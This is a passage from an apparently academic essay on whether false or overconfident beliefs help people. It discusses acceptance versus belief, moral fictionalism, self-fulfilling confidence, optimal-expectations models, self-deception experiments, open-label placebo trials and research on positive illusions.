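The two sides therefore give her almost the same practical advice. If there is no pill, both can tell her to spend time with people who have recovered and avoid the survival figures. But if she wanted to hold only the beliefs she should, which side she accepted could change what she did. As an evidentialist, she might go back to the figures to correct her belief, and so lose the 15 points.

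Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, thinks the disagreement disappears once both sides say which goal they have in mind. Given the goal of believing what is true, the patient should expect to die, but given the goal of staying alive, she should expect to live. This explains why both answers sound right, but she can't follow both. It also leaves open which goal should come first, though for most people in her position it would surely be staying alive.

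### Accepting something without believing it

The patient might not need the belief if she could get the same benefit by acting as if she will recover. People can act as if something is true for practical reasons. Hieronymi points out in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* that someone can suppose a thing simply because supposing it will move an argument forward. Philosophers use the term "acceptance" for a more lasting version of this.

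L. Jonathan Cohen gave an influential account of the difference between belief and acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He says that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and base her whole case on it while believing that he is guilty. She needn't accept his innocence when he asks her for a loan. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a similar view held by Patrick Bondy, who thinks people have direct voluntary control over what they accept.

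In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), Michael Bratman describes someone planning a large building project who has to decide whether he can afford to do it all at once. Suppose each of five subcontractors says that his part will cost between $8,000 and $12,000. The planner takes the top figure for granted each time and budgets for $60,000. If a friend then offers a prize for the closest guess at the final bill, the planner will guess about $50,000. He expected that amount all along, but he budgets for the higher figure because running out of money halfway through would be much worse than having some left over.

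Bratman says beliefs should respond to evidence and shouldn't change with the practical context. Acceptance can respond to the harm a mistake would do, and to other practical needs, such as keeping a plan simple or cooperating with others. The planner errs on the safe side, as error management theory says people should, without overestimating the bill.

Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, draws a less sharp line between belief and acceptance, holding that belief requires a willingness to take something as given when deciding. Sully, a baseball fan, can win $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year, or $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. He remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he takes the second bet without calculating any probabilities. His friend Mack also takes it, but only after considering whether he might have the year wrong. Weatherson thinks that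 only Sully treats the 2004 result as given, and that most people take different things as given for different questions, much as they use one map for driving and another for hiking. However, he doesn't think this willingness is enough for belief, so he needn't say that Bratman's planner believes the bill will be $60,000.

Acceptance is a form of direct change, because it changes how a person makes decisions without changing her estimate of the odds. When hiring staff, the founder could accept that her company will still exist in two years, since she can't run it sensibly on any other assumption. But she should drop that premise when the bank asks for her house as collateral. To accept something is to treat it as settled while it is still uncertain, which does harm when a decision depends on the odds.

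Whether acceptance would work for the patient depends on how the belief helps her. If hopeful patients recover more often because they do their exercises and keep their appointments, she can accept that she will recover, do the same things and gain the full 15 points. But if they recover more often because hope calms them, acceptance may do nothing for her. Rinard raises this second possibility in reply to evidentialists who recommend acceptance. The reply is a good one if expectations themselves have such effects, which is a question for placebo research.

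Acceptance can also limit the damage if she does acquire the belief. Suppose her doctors offer a second, unpleasant treatment that would add 20 percentage points to her chance of surviving. If she is sure she will live anyway, she may refuse it and keep her 20% chance. Without the belief, she would have taken the treatment and had a 25% chance. But she could believe that she will survive and still accept the doctors' figures when deciding about treatment, just as a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty. She would then have a 40% chance. However, thinking about the figures may destroy the belief.

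### Keeping morality as a useful fiction

Fictionalists propose to keep a whole way of talking and thinking as make-believe because it is useful. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), the philosopher Richard Joyce proposes this for morality. He argues that when people call an act wrong, they imply that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. He thinks there are no such reasons, so nothing is wrong in the sense people intend. Under his proposal, people could still say that stealing is wrong, and feel guilty at the thought of stealing, while being ready in a philosophy seminar to deny that it is wrong.

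Joyce thinks moral thoughts are useful because they protect people from temptation. He compares them to the thought of a man who wants to get fit and tells himself he must do fifty sit-ups a day. Nothing terrible would happen if he did forty-eight, but if he lets himself think about that each time, he will soon be doing none, so it helps him to think "I must".

Joyce doesn't need to show that the fiction works as well as sincere belief. Someone convinced that moral claims are untrue has already lost the belief, so her alternative to the fiction is to give up moral talk altogether. The proposal has little to offer people who think some moral claims are true.

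### "Believing in" a project

In the LessWrong essay *Believing In*, Salamon (2024) finds something like acceptance in everyday speech. At an early CFAR class, Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". Salamon at first thought they were confused, but later decided that people use "believing in" for something different and sensible. To believe in a bakery, a novel or a friend is to think that effort put into it will be worthwhile, and often to put in some effort oneself. Salamon compares predictions to bets on things the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" to backing a crowdfunding campaign, whose success depends partly on its backers. Wanting the bakery is a good reason to believe in it, even though wanting snow is no evidence that it will snow.

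Salamon's main example is a difficult email. Aiming to finish it in three hours helps the writer decide how long to spend looking for a word or whether to redo a paragraph. The target helps even if she doesn't expect to meet it because she knows such emails take ten hours on average, including interruptions and second thoughts.

The essay also offers a test for telling "believing in" from deception. A statement passes if it would still have its effect on listeners who could see how the speaker arrived at it. If the founder tells investors that she has a 70% chance of success, and they learn that she talked herself into the figure, they will ignore it. If she instead tells them that she has put her savings into the company and explains how it might work, they can know why she is saying so and still want to join her. She may persuade fewer investors this way if they also respond to private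 confidence, as the Munich employers did.

Some readers of *Believing In* doubted that the phrase carries this meaning. One said that when he tells a friend "I believe in you", he means he would bet on the friend's success. Another thought that the prediction and the commitment reinforce each other, since thinking that a project can succeed is a good reason to support it. Both are right that people often mean the two things at once, but someone can make the commitment without the prediction. *Little Echo*, a short LessWrong post, quotes "I believe that we will win", a slogan of the United States men's team at the 2014 World Cup. A supporter could sing it at every match without thinking that the team would win the tournament.

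It is sometimes hard to say whether a thought is a prediction. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, children fight mock battles in zero gravity, and Ender tells his team that the enemy's gate is down. As a statement of fact this is false or meaningless, because no direction there is down. But it helps the children move better, because it breaks their habit, left over from walking along corridors, of treating the gate as straight ahead.

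In other cases the forecast and the advice are harder to separate. Someone in low spirits may expect nothing good from the day and stay in bed, which makes the forecast come true. She could get up and act as she would if she expected a good day, without predicting one. If she can't do that, an overoptimistic forecast that gets her up may still be better for her than staying in bed.

### Make-believe under temptation

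A person who only accepts something can remember at any moment that she doesn't believe it. Suppose the impatient student pretends that an evening's revision has a 0.7 chance of paying off. She works while she is absorbed in the pretence, but if she asks whether it is true, she goes back to her real estimate of 0.5 and rests. She is most likely to ask when she is tired and wants an excuse.

Joyce answers that people commit to the fiction in advance and don't decide again each time they are tempted. Habit then keeps them from stepping outside it. This may be true of moral rules people have followed since childhood, but it is less plausible for a pretence the student took up on Sunday.

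Unlike the student's pretence, the sit-up rule can survive scrutiny, because the man has a true belief that supports it. If Ainslie is right about personal rules, stopping at forty-eight today will make him expect to stop early tomorrow. That gives him a reason to finish even when he remembers that the number fifty is arbitrary.

Pretence has one advantage over false belief, which is that bad news can't refute it. A student who believes she has a 0.7 chance may give up after a low mark, but one who was only acting as if she did need not. Salamon says it took about 20 hours of practice to learn to separate targets from predictions, by playing difficult games and trying hard to win while knowing that winning was unlikely. This was hard at first because missing a target felt shameful. *Conviction without self-deception*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly claims that swimmers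 can feel the excitement and focus of certain victory without predicting it. These writers show that some people can do this, but not how many could learn to, or whether they could still do it after a frightening diagnosis.

### When acting as if turns into belief

Pascal expected that people who acted as if they believed would end up believing. If that usually happens, acceptance is a slow way of acquiring a false belief rather than a substitute for one. The debaters are the best evidence that it can happen quickly, because a few minutes of preparing to argue an assigned side shifted their beliefs. A lawyer who spends months defending a client she believes is guilty may well become less sure of the client's guilt.

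But the search for arguments may be what changed the debaters' minds. Bratman's planner doesn't look for reasons to think that every subcontractor will charge the maximum, so budgeting for it gives him little reason to expect it. The woman who told Yudkowsky that she had come to believe in God had also begun by acting as if she did, but he doubted that she actually believed.

Whether someone who acts as if a claim were true also believes it depends partly on what belief is. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends the view that to fully believe a statement, a person must live accordingly as well as sincerely agree with it. If so, a patient who says that she will probably die, but who plans, talks and reacts in every part of her life like someone who will live, is at least partway to believing that she will live. A planner who uses a $60,000 figure but drops it as soon as someone offers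 him a prize for guessing correctly is not partway to believing it. People who accept a claim for practical purposes can check whether they believe it by asking what they would bet if the only thing at stake was being right.

The patient may hope to fail that check, since a belief might calm her in a way that acceptance doesn't. But then she would have the false belief and might refuse the second treatment because of it.

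## Benefits that come from the belief itself: self-fulfilling confidence, comfort and placebos

Some people gain from a false belief without choosing anything differently, like Van Leeuwen's nervous soccer player. If two patients make the same choices but one sleeps better because she expects to live, the other can't get that benefit by copying her decisions. Armstrong's reweighted utilities don't help either, because they guarantee only that two people will make the same choices.

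When a benefit comes from the belief itself, the only substitute is something else that produces the same mental state or effect, such as a sedative, a breathing exercise, or a change of goals that leaves a patient with less to fear.

### Confidence that improves its own odds

The philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a dangerous leap unlike any she has tried. If she is confident, she keeps her nerve and clears the gap, but if she doubts herself, she hesitates until she is exhausted, and falls. The philosopher Jennifer Carr quotes James's advice in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself".

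This is true if confidence guarantees success, but confidence may only improve the odds. Suppose the climber's chance of clearing the gap is 0.3 + 0.5 × her confidence, where her confidence is the probability she gives to clearing it.

| Her confidence | Her actual chance | Is she accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | No, too low |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | No, too high |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | No, too high |

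Her confidence c is accurate only if it equals her chance of success, 0.3 + 0.5c, which happens at c = 0.6. If she is 90% confident, her chance rises to 75%, so the belief helps her even though it is false. James's advice therefore needs a qualification to cover cases like this.

A timid climber can get much of the benefit of confidence from a true belief. If she starts with a confidence of 0.2 and learns how her confidence affects her odds, she can raise it to 0.6, and her chance of survival rises from 40% to 60%. She needs a false belief only to gain another 15 or 20 percentage points, and she would have to avoid checking that belief. If she is 90% confident and notices that her chance is 75%, she will lower her confidence to 0.75, which lowers her chance to 67.5%. Each further correction halves the remaining gap between her confidence and 0.6.

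A bolder decision rule would get her to jump at 60%, but it wouldn't help her clear the gap, whereas practice might. Suppose practice on safe ground had added 15 percentage points to her chance at every level of confidence. Her chance would then be 0.45 + 0.5c, and the only accurate confidence would be 0.9. Her chance would rise by 30 points in all, because better odds justify more confidence, which improves the odds again. She would do better than the overconfident climber without believing anything false. But a climber who is already on the ledge has no time to practise.

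The false belief can also make another choice worse, as in Pinker's thermometer example. If a rescue party has an 80% chance of reaching the climber in time, the overconfident climber still jumps, and she is 5 points worse off than if she had waited.

*Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, by the economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite, models this kind of benefit. People in the model perform better when they are confident, so they can gain from remembering their successes better than their failures. Suppose the climber makes many such jumps and forgets two out of every three failures. If she clears 75 of 100 gaps, she will remember 75 successes and about 8 failures, a success rate of about 90%. Her confidence therefore stays at 90%, and her chance of clearing each gap stays at 75%. With an accurate memory, both would settle at 60%. Her bias can last through years of experience, as long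 as she doesn't suspect her memory.

In *Grit*, the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that people often give up on long projects because setbacks convince them they won't succeed. Perseverance requires some resistance to real evidence of failure. Morton and Paul think this resistance is often irrational but can be rational, because evidence rarely settles exactly when someone should change her mind. A novelist with twenty rejections may reasonably wait for more evidence than a bystander would before deciding that she can't get published. The same leeway would help the climber, because if her evidence allowed any figure from 0.30 to 0.35 in place of the 0.3, she could defend any confidence from 0.6 to 0.7.

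### When several beliefs would be accurate

Suppose hesitation lowers the climber's chances more sharply at a different gap. She has a 90% chance of crossing if her confidence is above one half, and a 20% chance otherwise. Either 20% or 90% confidence would then be accurate, but she will probably fall if she is 20% confident and probably live if she is 90% confident. She can choose the better belief without making any mistake.

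Abram Demski describes a formal version of this choice in *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory), and credits the ideas first to Scott Garrabrant. In the usual theory, a person starts with probabilities and works out what she should do. In FixDT, she starts with a rule f that gives, for any probability p she might adopt, the probability that would then be correct. She may adopt only a fixed point, a value for which f(p) = p. If there are several, she should adopt the one with the highest expected utility. Under this theory, the climber should be 90% confident at the second gap, but at the first gap she may adopt only 60%.

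Some situations have no fixed point. Carr mentions an out-of-work actor in the television comedy *Arrested Development* who is auditioning to play a frightened prisoner. He is more likely to get the part if he thinks he won't, because his fear will be real. Suppose his chance is 90% if he puts it below one half, and 10% otherwise. Any chance he gives himself will then be wrong, and he gains from a pessimistic belief. Demski avoids such cases by requiring that f have no sudden jumps, which guarantees at least one fixed point. With the jump smoothed out, the actor's fixed point would be close to one half.

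It is harder to discover that a better fixed point exists. A timid climber who gives herself a 20% chance at gaps of the second kind will fall four times in five. Her results match her forecast, so they give her no reason to revise it. She sees only what happens at the confidence she has, not what would have happened at 0.9. Demski argues that a learner can probably find fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, as 0.6 does at the first gap, but not ones that repel them.

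Unfortunately, the attracting fixed points can be the bad ones. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause the runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs increase. The network could publish figures 10% below its real estimates, but viewers who noticed would add the 10% back.

### Whether aiming at truth favours confidence

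Philosophers have asked whether self-fulfilling confidence could be justified by the aim of having true beliefs, apart from any practical benefit. Carr's main example is a woman who wants to do a handstand. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells her that her chance of success will equal her confidence. Any level of confidence from 0 to 1 would then match her chance of success.

Suppose that, before she heard this, she would have put her chance of success at 50%, assuming it was true. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she should now be 50% confident. But if she is certain of either success or failure, that outcome will happen and her belief will be perfectly accurate, while a confidence of 50% will be off by 50 percentage points whatever happens. So if she should hold whatever belief will bring her closest to the truth, she should be certain one way or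 the other.

Carr reports that Hilary Greaves accepted this conclusion in 2013. Carr rejects it and keeps conditionalization, but admits that this has a drawback. Philosophers had hoped to justify the rules of rational belief by showing that following them brings people as close as possible to the truth. If breaking a rule can bring someone closer, the rule needs a different justification.

The climber's case raises the same issue. A common way to score a belief is to square the difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she clears the gap and 0 if she falls. At the first gap, with a confidence of 0.6, her average squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. At 0.9 it is 0.21, and at 1 it is 0.20. So her belief is closer to the outcome when she is certain of success, even though her chance is then only 80%. More confidence makes the outcome more predictable,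 and this outweighs the harm of overrating her chance.

A belief can therefore be accurate by matching the odds or by being close to what happens, and someone who can influence the outcome may have to choose between the two. Matching the odds seems the better standard for a person's beliefs. A climber who knew her chance of success was 80% but was also certain she would succeed would be contradicting herself.

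Carr also describes a case from the philosopher Selim Berker, in which a patient will recover if she believes that she will, although 80% of people with her illness don't recover. Most people would agree that the aim of having true beliefs doesn't require her to believe it. But she has an excellent practical reason to believe it, and unlike Rinard's patient, she would be right.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

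A woman who overrates her chance of promotion may enjoy looking forward to it for months, even if she never gets it. Brunnermeier and Parker built an economic model around this pleasure in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In the model, a person's happiness at any moment depends partly on what she expects in the future. Her "optimal" beliefs are those that give her the highest average happiness over her life, calculated with the true probabilities. She doesn't choose these beliefs or know that they are biased, but she bases all her decisions on them.

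Suppose the woman gets 0.1 units of pleasure from each percentage point by which she overrates her chance. Overrating her chance also leads her to spend too much in advance. A slightly wrong budget is almost as good as the best one, but the harm grows with the square of the error. Suppose an error of one point does 0.01 units of harm.

| Points by which she overrates her chance | Pleasure | Harm from overspending | Net gain |
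|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 |

A little optimism is better than none, and the best amount in this example is 5 points. If her mistakes did more harm, the best amount would be smaller. So Brunnermeier and Parker predict that people will be more realistic when they have more to lose.

The woman would do better still if she could enjoy the optimistic belief and budget by the accurate one. Brunnermeier and Parker rule this out by assuming that the same belief has to serve both purposes. In their main model, any change in behaviour that a false belief causes makes the person worse off, as Pinker would expect, and the entire benefit comes from anticipation.

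Real people may be able to partly separate the two. The woman could accept the accurate figure when she budgets, as Bratman's planner accepts a high estimate of his bill, though thinking about that figure might spoil her pleasure. She could also imagine the promotion without expecting it. Brunnermeier and Parker's model explains why people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average but let their owners dream of a huge prize. Someone who knows the odds can also buy a ticket for the daydream, if she values it enough. Daydreaming is probably less enjoyable than expecting to win, but it won't lead her to spend money she hasn't won.

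The model leaves out disappointment. If expecting the promotion would make the woman more upset about missing it, a lower estimate may be better for her.

Evidence from Huntington disease, an inherited illness that typically ends healthy life at around 50, fits the assumption that people act on their comforting beliefs. A genetic test predicts the disease perfectly and takes little time or money, yet Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that fewer than 10% of people at risk took it before they had symptoms. Their paper *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013) reports that untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it behaved differently. Comforting beliefs may therefore lead some untested people to plan for a longer life than they will have.

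People may distort their beliefs mainly to relieve anxiety. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it meant something bad, especially when the pattern was ambiguous. But the experiments found no wishful thinking when the patterns could mean a gain. This counts against the idea that people think wishfully because they enjoy anticipating good things, which should apply to gains too. If the main motive is to relieve anxiety, anything else that relieved it might remove the need for a false belief.

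### How much comfort self-deception brings

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, tested whether people would give up money for encouraging beliefs, and whether those beliefs encouraged them. They asked 85 Princeton students who knew no Korean to classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like". An answer was correct if it matched the majority view of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned 2 cents.

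The students then went through the same characters in a new order. This time, before seeing each character, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and then they classified it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned 2 cents. In one group, the three students with the most accurate guesses would also win $40. In the other, the $40 went to the three with the most accurate classifications. Nobody learned how they were doing until the end.

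A student might guess "male" and then see a character she had earlier called female. She could admit that she had guessed wrong, or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing her mind couldn't make the guess correct, but it could make her feel closer to winning. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also counted how often students reversed a classification that had agreed with their guess.

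| | $40 for the best classifications | $40 for the best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed a classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Reversed a classification that already matched | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

The difference was more than twice as large when the $40 depended on guesses, so the students deceived themselves more when they had more to gain from feeling lucky. The 30 strongest self-deceivers were the most accurate at first, with 66.2% of their classifications correct, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second round. They lost only about 7 cents each in classification payments, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give up much for this feeling.

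Moderate self-deceivers rated themselves more confident after a classification that matched their guess, but the strongest self-deceivers did not. On average, the boost to confidence was greatest for students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses, when blind guessing should be right about half the time. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think students stop believing a higher rate because it looks too good to be true, though they didn't measure suspicion directly. The result is only indirect evidence about comfort, because the students rated their confidence in a classification, not their happiness or their hopes of winning.

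People may keep making a claim that no longer comforts them to avoid concluding that it is false. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student with little to show for six years of work, who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish, she threw her drink at him. On their theory, people infer what they believe partly from what they hear themselves say. Saying "I will finish" may not convince her, but if she said "I won't finish", she would believe it at once. So she keeps saying she will finish, which leaves her touchy instead of calm.

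An older experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, described by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, also suggests that people lose the comfort of a false belief when they are aware of deceiving themselves. People held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them that their tolerance after exercise would show whether they had a healthy heart. On the second test, most people changed how long they lasted in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. The minority who later admitted trying to influence the result remained pessimistic about their hearts.

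Feedback can also end the comfort. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had cheated on one test by looking at the answers overestimated how well they would do on the next, although they could see that it came without answers. They overestimated again on the test after that, but after two disappointing results, their predictions for the following test were no longer significantly too high. A comforting belief is likely to last longer when its holder gets no feedback, as in the Korean character experiment, or avoids it, as most people at risk of Huntington disease do.

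### Placebos that patients know to be placebos

A patient who takes a sugar pill she thinks is a painkiller may feel less pain. Researchers have traced part of this relief to the body's own opioids, so expectations can affect the body as well as choices. But the doctor has to deceive her. In trials of "open-label" placebos, doctors tell patients that the pill contains no active drug. If it still helps, the false belief that it contains one isn't necessary.

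*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. It compared open-label placebos with no treatment, a waiting list, usual care, or the same placebo with an explanation that did not encourage people to expect a benefit. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
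|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Self-reported outcomes | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| With an encouraging explanation | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Without one | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

An effect of 0.35 means that a typical person with an open-label placebo does better than about 64% of people without one. Earlier reviews of trials with patients reported effects of 0.72 and 0.88, so the estimate has shrunk as researchers have run more trials.

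The most important result is that people who took open-label placebos said they felt better, but measurements of their bodies and behaviour showed no clear improvement. The objective evidence is limited, however, especially for patients. Only five of the 66 objective measures in the review came from trials with patients.

Self-reports are hard to interpret because nobody in these trials can be blind to the treatment. In an ordinary drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the drug or the placebo, so both groups have similar hopes. Here, one group knows it is getting something, and the other usually knows it is getting nothing extra. The first group may report less pain to please the researchers, and the second may report more out of disappointment. By the usual standard, every trial in the review could have been rated at high risk of bias for this reason. Fendel and colleagues relaxed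 the standard, arguing that patients' knowledge of the treatment is part of how it works. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether patients felt better or only said so. Even by the relaxed standard, only two of the 60 trials had a low risk of bias.

The benefit of a placebo can be modest. In the 2024 trial *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, patients given a placebo injection rated their pain right after treatment 0.61 points lower on an 11-point scale than patients given usual care. In the placebo group, 20 of the 44 patients reported that their pain had fallen by at least 30%, compared with 18 of the 47 given usual care. Over the year of follow-up, the effect on pain was not significant.

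Placebo research supports the general idea that expectations can affect the body, which is relevant to Rinard's patient, whose survival depends partly on hope. But the trials in Fendel and colleagues' review dealt with problems such as back pain, hay fever and fatigue, and they are not evidence that hope would help her survive.

### What these patients believe

A patient who takes an open-label placebo correctly believes that the pill contains no drug, but some of her other beliefs may be less accurate. Doctors in most of the trials gave patients some version of a standard explanation: the placebo effect is powerful, the body responds to placebos automatically, a positive attitude isn't necessary, and it is important to take the pills faithfully. The word "powerful" overstates an average effect of 0.35. A patient who takes it literally may replace a false belief about what is in the pill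 with a false belief about how much it will help.

The explanation given with an open-label placebo may also produce much of the benefit. Open-label placebos had no clear effect in trials that left out the encouragement, but there were only eight such comparisons, and the difference between trials with and without encouragement was not statistically significant. The editorial *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* (2026) describes a study of people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Their pain fell over time when the open-label placebo came with positive instructions and rose when the instructions were neutral.

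If the patient's relief depends on what she expects, she is in much the same position as the climber. Suppose that taking the pill each day lowers her pain by 0.5 points, and that every point of relief she expects adds another 0.5. The only accurate expectation is then a fall of 1 point. If the word "powerful" leads her to expect 3 points, she gets 2, which is less than she expected but more than an accurate belief would give her. If her relief depended only on the daily routine, an accurate belief would give her as much relief as a false one.

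Some patients may take the pill without any definite expectation, because they think "it can't hurt to try". In a few trials, researchers gave the placebo alongside a real drug so that the body might learn to respond to the placebo alone. This learned response might not depend on what the patient believes.

Researchers could test whether exaggeration matters by giving every patient the same open-label placebo and varying only the description. They could tell one group that the effect is powerful and another that patients report a small improvement on average. They would then ask everyone how much relief they expect. If both groups improved equally, an honest description would be enough. If the first group improved more, and objective measures confirmed it, some of the benefit would depend on exaggerated expectations.

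## Does inaccurate confidence improve performance and wellbeing?

Pinker and Galef argue that people can get the benefits of a false belief in other ways, but if overrating oneself has no benefits, people don't need an alternative to it. McKay and Dennett's exception for positive illusions also depends on those illusions being beneficial.

The modern case for inaccurate confidence comes from Taylor and Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). They argued that most healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too bright a future, although psychologists had long treated accurate self-knowledge as a sign of mental health. In the studies they reviewed, most people rated themselves above average on desirable traits, and college students rated themselves more favourably than observers did. People also felt they had more control over dice when they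 threw the dice themselves. Moderately depressed people and people with low self-esteem tended to give more balanced answers.

Taylor and Brown linked these illusions to happiness, concern for others and productive work. Confident people try harder when their chances are poor, and although some of them fail, Taylor and Brown expected persistence to produce good results more often than giving up. They acknowledged that most of the evidence about mood was correlational, so happiness might cause the illusions. One exception was a 1982 experiment in which McFarland and Ross led some people to credit themselves for a success or blame the task for a failure. These people felt better after succeeding, and less bad after failing, than people led to the opposite explanations. So flattering explanations can improve mood, but they may also be correct.

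Colvin and Block criticised Taylor and Brown's article in 1994. In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, published the same year, Taylor and Brown replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common the illusions are, and that the evidence for the benefits came later. But the benefits count in favour of illusions only if the people who benefit are mistaken. Taylor and Brown had written that most people can't be better than average, which is not strictly true. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident each, and nine of the ten do better than that. Even if a group overrates itself as a whole, this doesn't tell us which of its members are wrong, and someone who calls herself an excellent driver may be right.

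Studies can show that overconfidence is common without showing whether it improves performance or wellbeing. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, Güner Gültekin and Akıncı (2025) asked 414 undergraduates in Istanbul to guess their instructor's favourite songs. The students overestimated how well they had done, but the experiment did not test whether this helped them.

### High self-views and inflated ones

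People who rate themselves highly might do well for three reasons. Their high opinion of themselves might help them whether or not it is accurate. They might be capable and know it. Or they might benefit from overestimating their ability, as the term "positive illusion" suggests.

Researchers have often measured how much people overrate themselves by subtracting ability from self-view, then checked whether people with larger differences are happier. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, use four imaginary people to show why this can mislead. In their example, happiness is exactly twice a person's self-view. The last two columns show what happiness would be if it depended only on ability, or only on the difference between self-view and ability.

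| | Self-view | Ability | Excess | Happiness if only self-view matters | Happiness if only ability matters | Happiness if only the excess matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Sam | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Tom | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Kate | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Correlation between excess and happiness | | | | 0.38 | −0.46 | 1.00 |
| Regression weight on self-view | | | | 2 | 0 | 2 |
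| Regression weight on ability | | | | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If happiness depends only on self-view, the amount by which people overrate themselves still has a correlation of 0.38 with happiness, so a researcher might conclude that overrating oneself helps. But Tom, who overrates himself by 1, is happier than Kate, who overrates herself by 4. If happiness depends only on ability, the correlation is −0.46, so overrating oneself looks harmful even though it has no effect.

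A regression avoids both mistakes by predicting happiness from self-view and ability together:

happiness = b₀ + b₁ × self-view + b₂ × ability

The weight b₁ measures how happiness varies with self-view among people of equal ability, and b₂ measures how it varies with ability among people with equal self-views. Humberg and colleagues conclude that overrating oneself is linked to happiness only if b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. b₂ must be negative because, of two people with equal self-views, the less able one overrates herself more, so she should be happier if overrating is what helps.

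Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf objected in 2017 that the method has the same fault as subtraction. Humberg and colleagues reply that the three considered only whether b₁ is larger than b₂. If b₁ were 5 and b₂ were 3, that condition would be met, but the result would still fail Humberg and colleagues' test because b₂ is positive. A more practical difficulty is that ability tests are imperfect. If a short test misses some of a person's real ability and she knows she has it, the regression will attribute the effect of that ability to her self-view.

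The regression also tests something narrower than whether a false belief would help. If only self-view matters, and raising it causes happiness, Sam would be happier if he rated his ability at 10 instead of 6, even though that belief would be badly wrong. But he could be just as happy with an accurate belief if he first became good at something. If only the excess of self-view over ability mattered, improving would not help him, because his happiness would depend on staying worse than he thought he was.

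### What the largest studies found

In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) used five studies with 2,823 people to compare six hypotheses, including that high self-views help, that inflated ones help, that accurate ones help, and that slightly overrating oneself is best. They measured how intelligent people thought they were, how they scored on intelligence tests, and how well adjusted they were. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how intelligent people thought they were. The researchers found a few signs that overrating itself helps, and little support for the hypotheses that accuracy or slight overrating is best.

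A much larger review, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), reached a more favourable conclusion about illusions. It combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 people and measured personal adjustment by life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and depression.

| | Correlation with adjustment | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures of overrating, self-reported adjustment | 0.18 | 237 | 117,141 |
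| Self-view checked against a test or other people's ratings | 0.20 | 25 | 5,589 |
| Overrating measured by self-report alone | 0.18 | 222 | 114,613 |
| Adjustment rated by other people | 0.12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Adjustment rated by mental health experts | 0.25 | 6 | 681 |
| People facing illness, unemployment or other adversity | 0.16 | 19 | 3,440 |

A correlation of 0.18 is small, accounting for about 3% of the differences between people. Most of the studies also used questionnaires about narcissism, social desirability or comparisons with other people, and didn't check the answers against anything. Someone who exaggerates her talents may exaggerate her happiness too. Using ratings by other people reduces this problem, and the correlation is then smaller but still positive.

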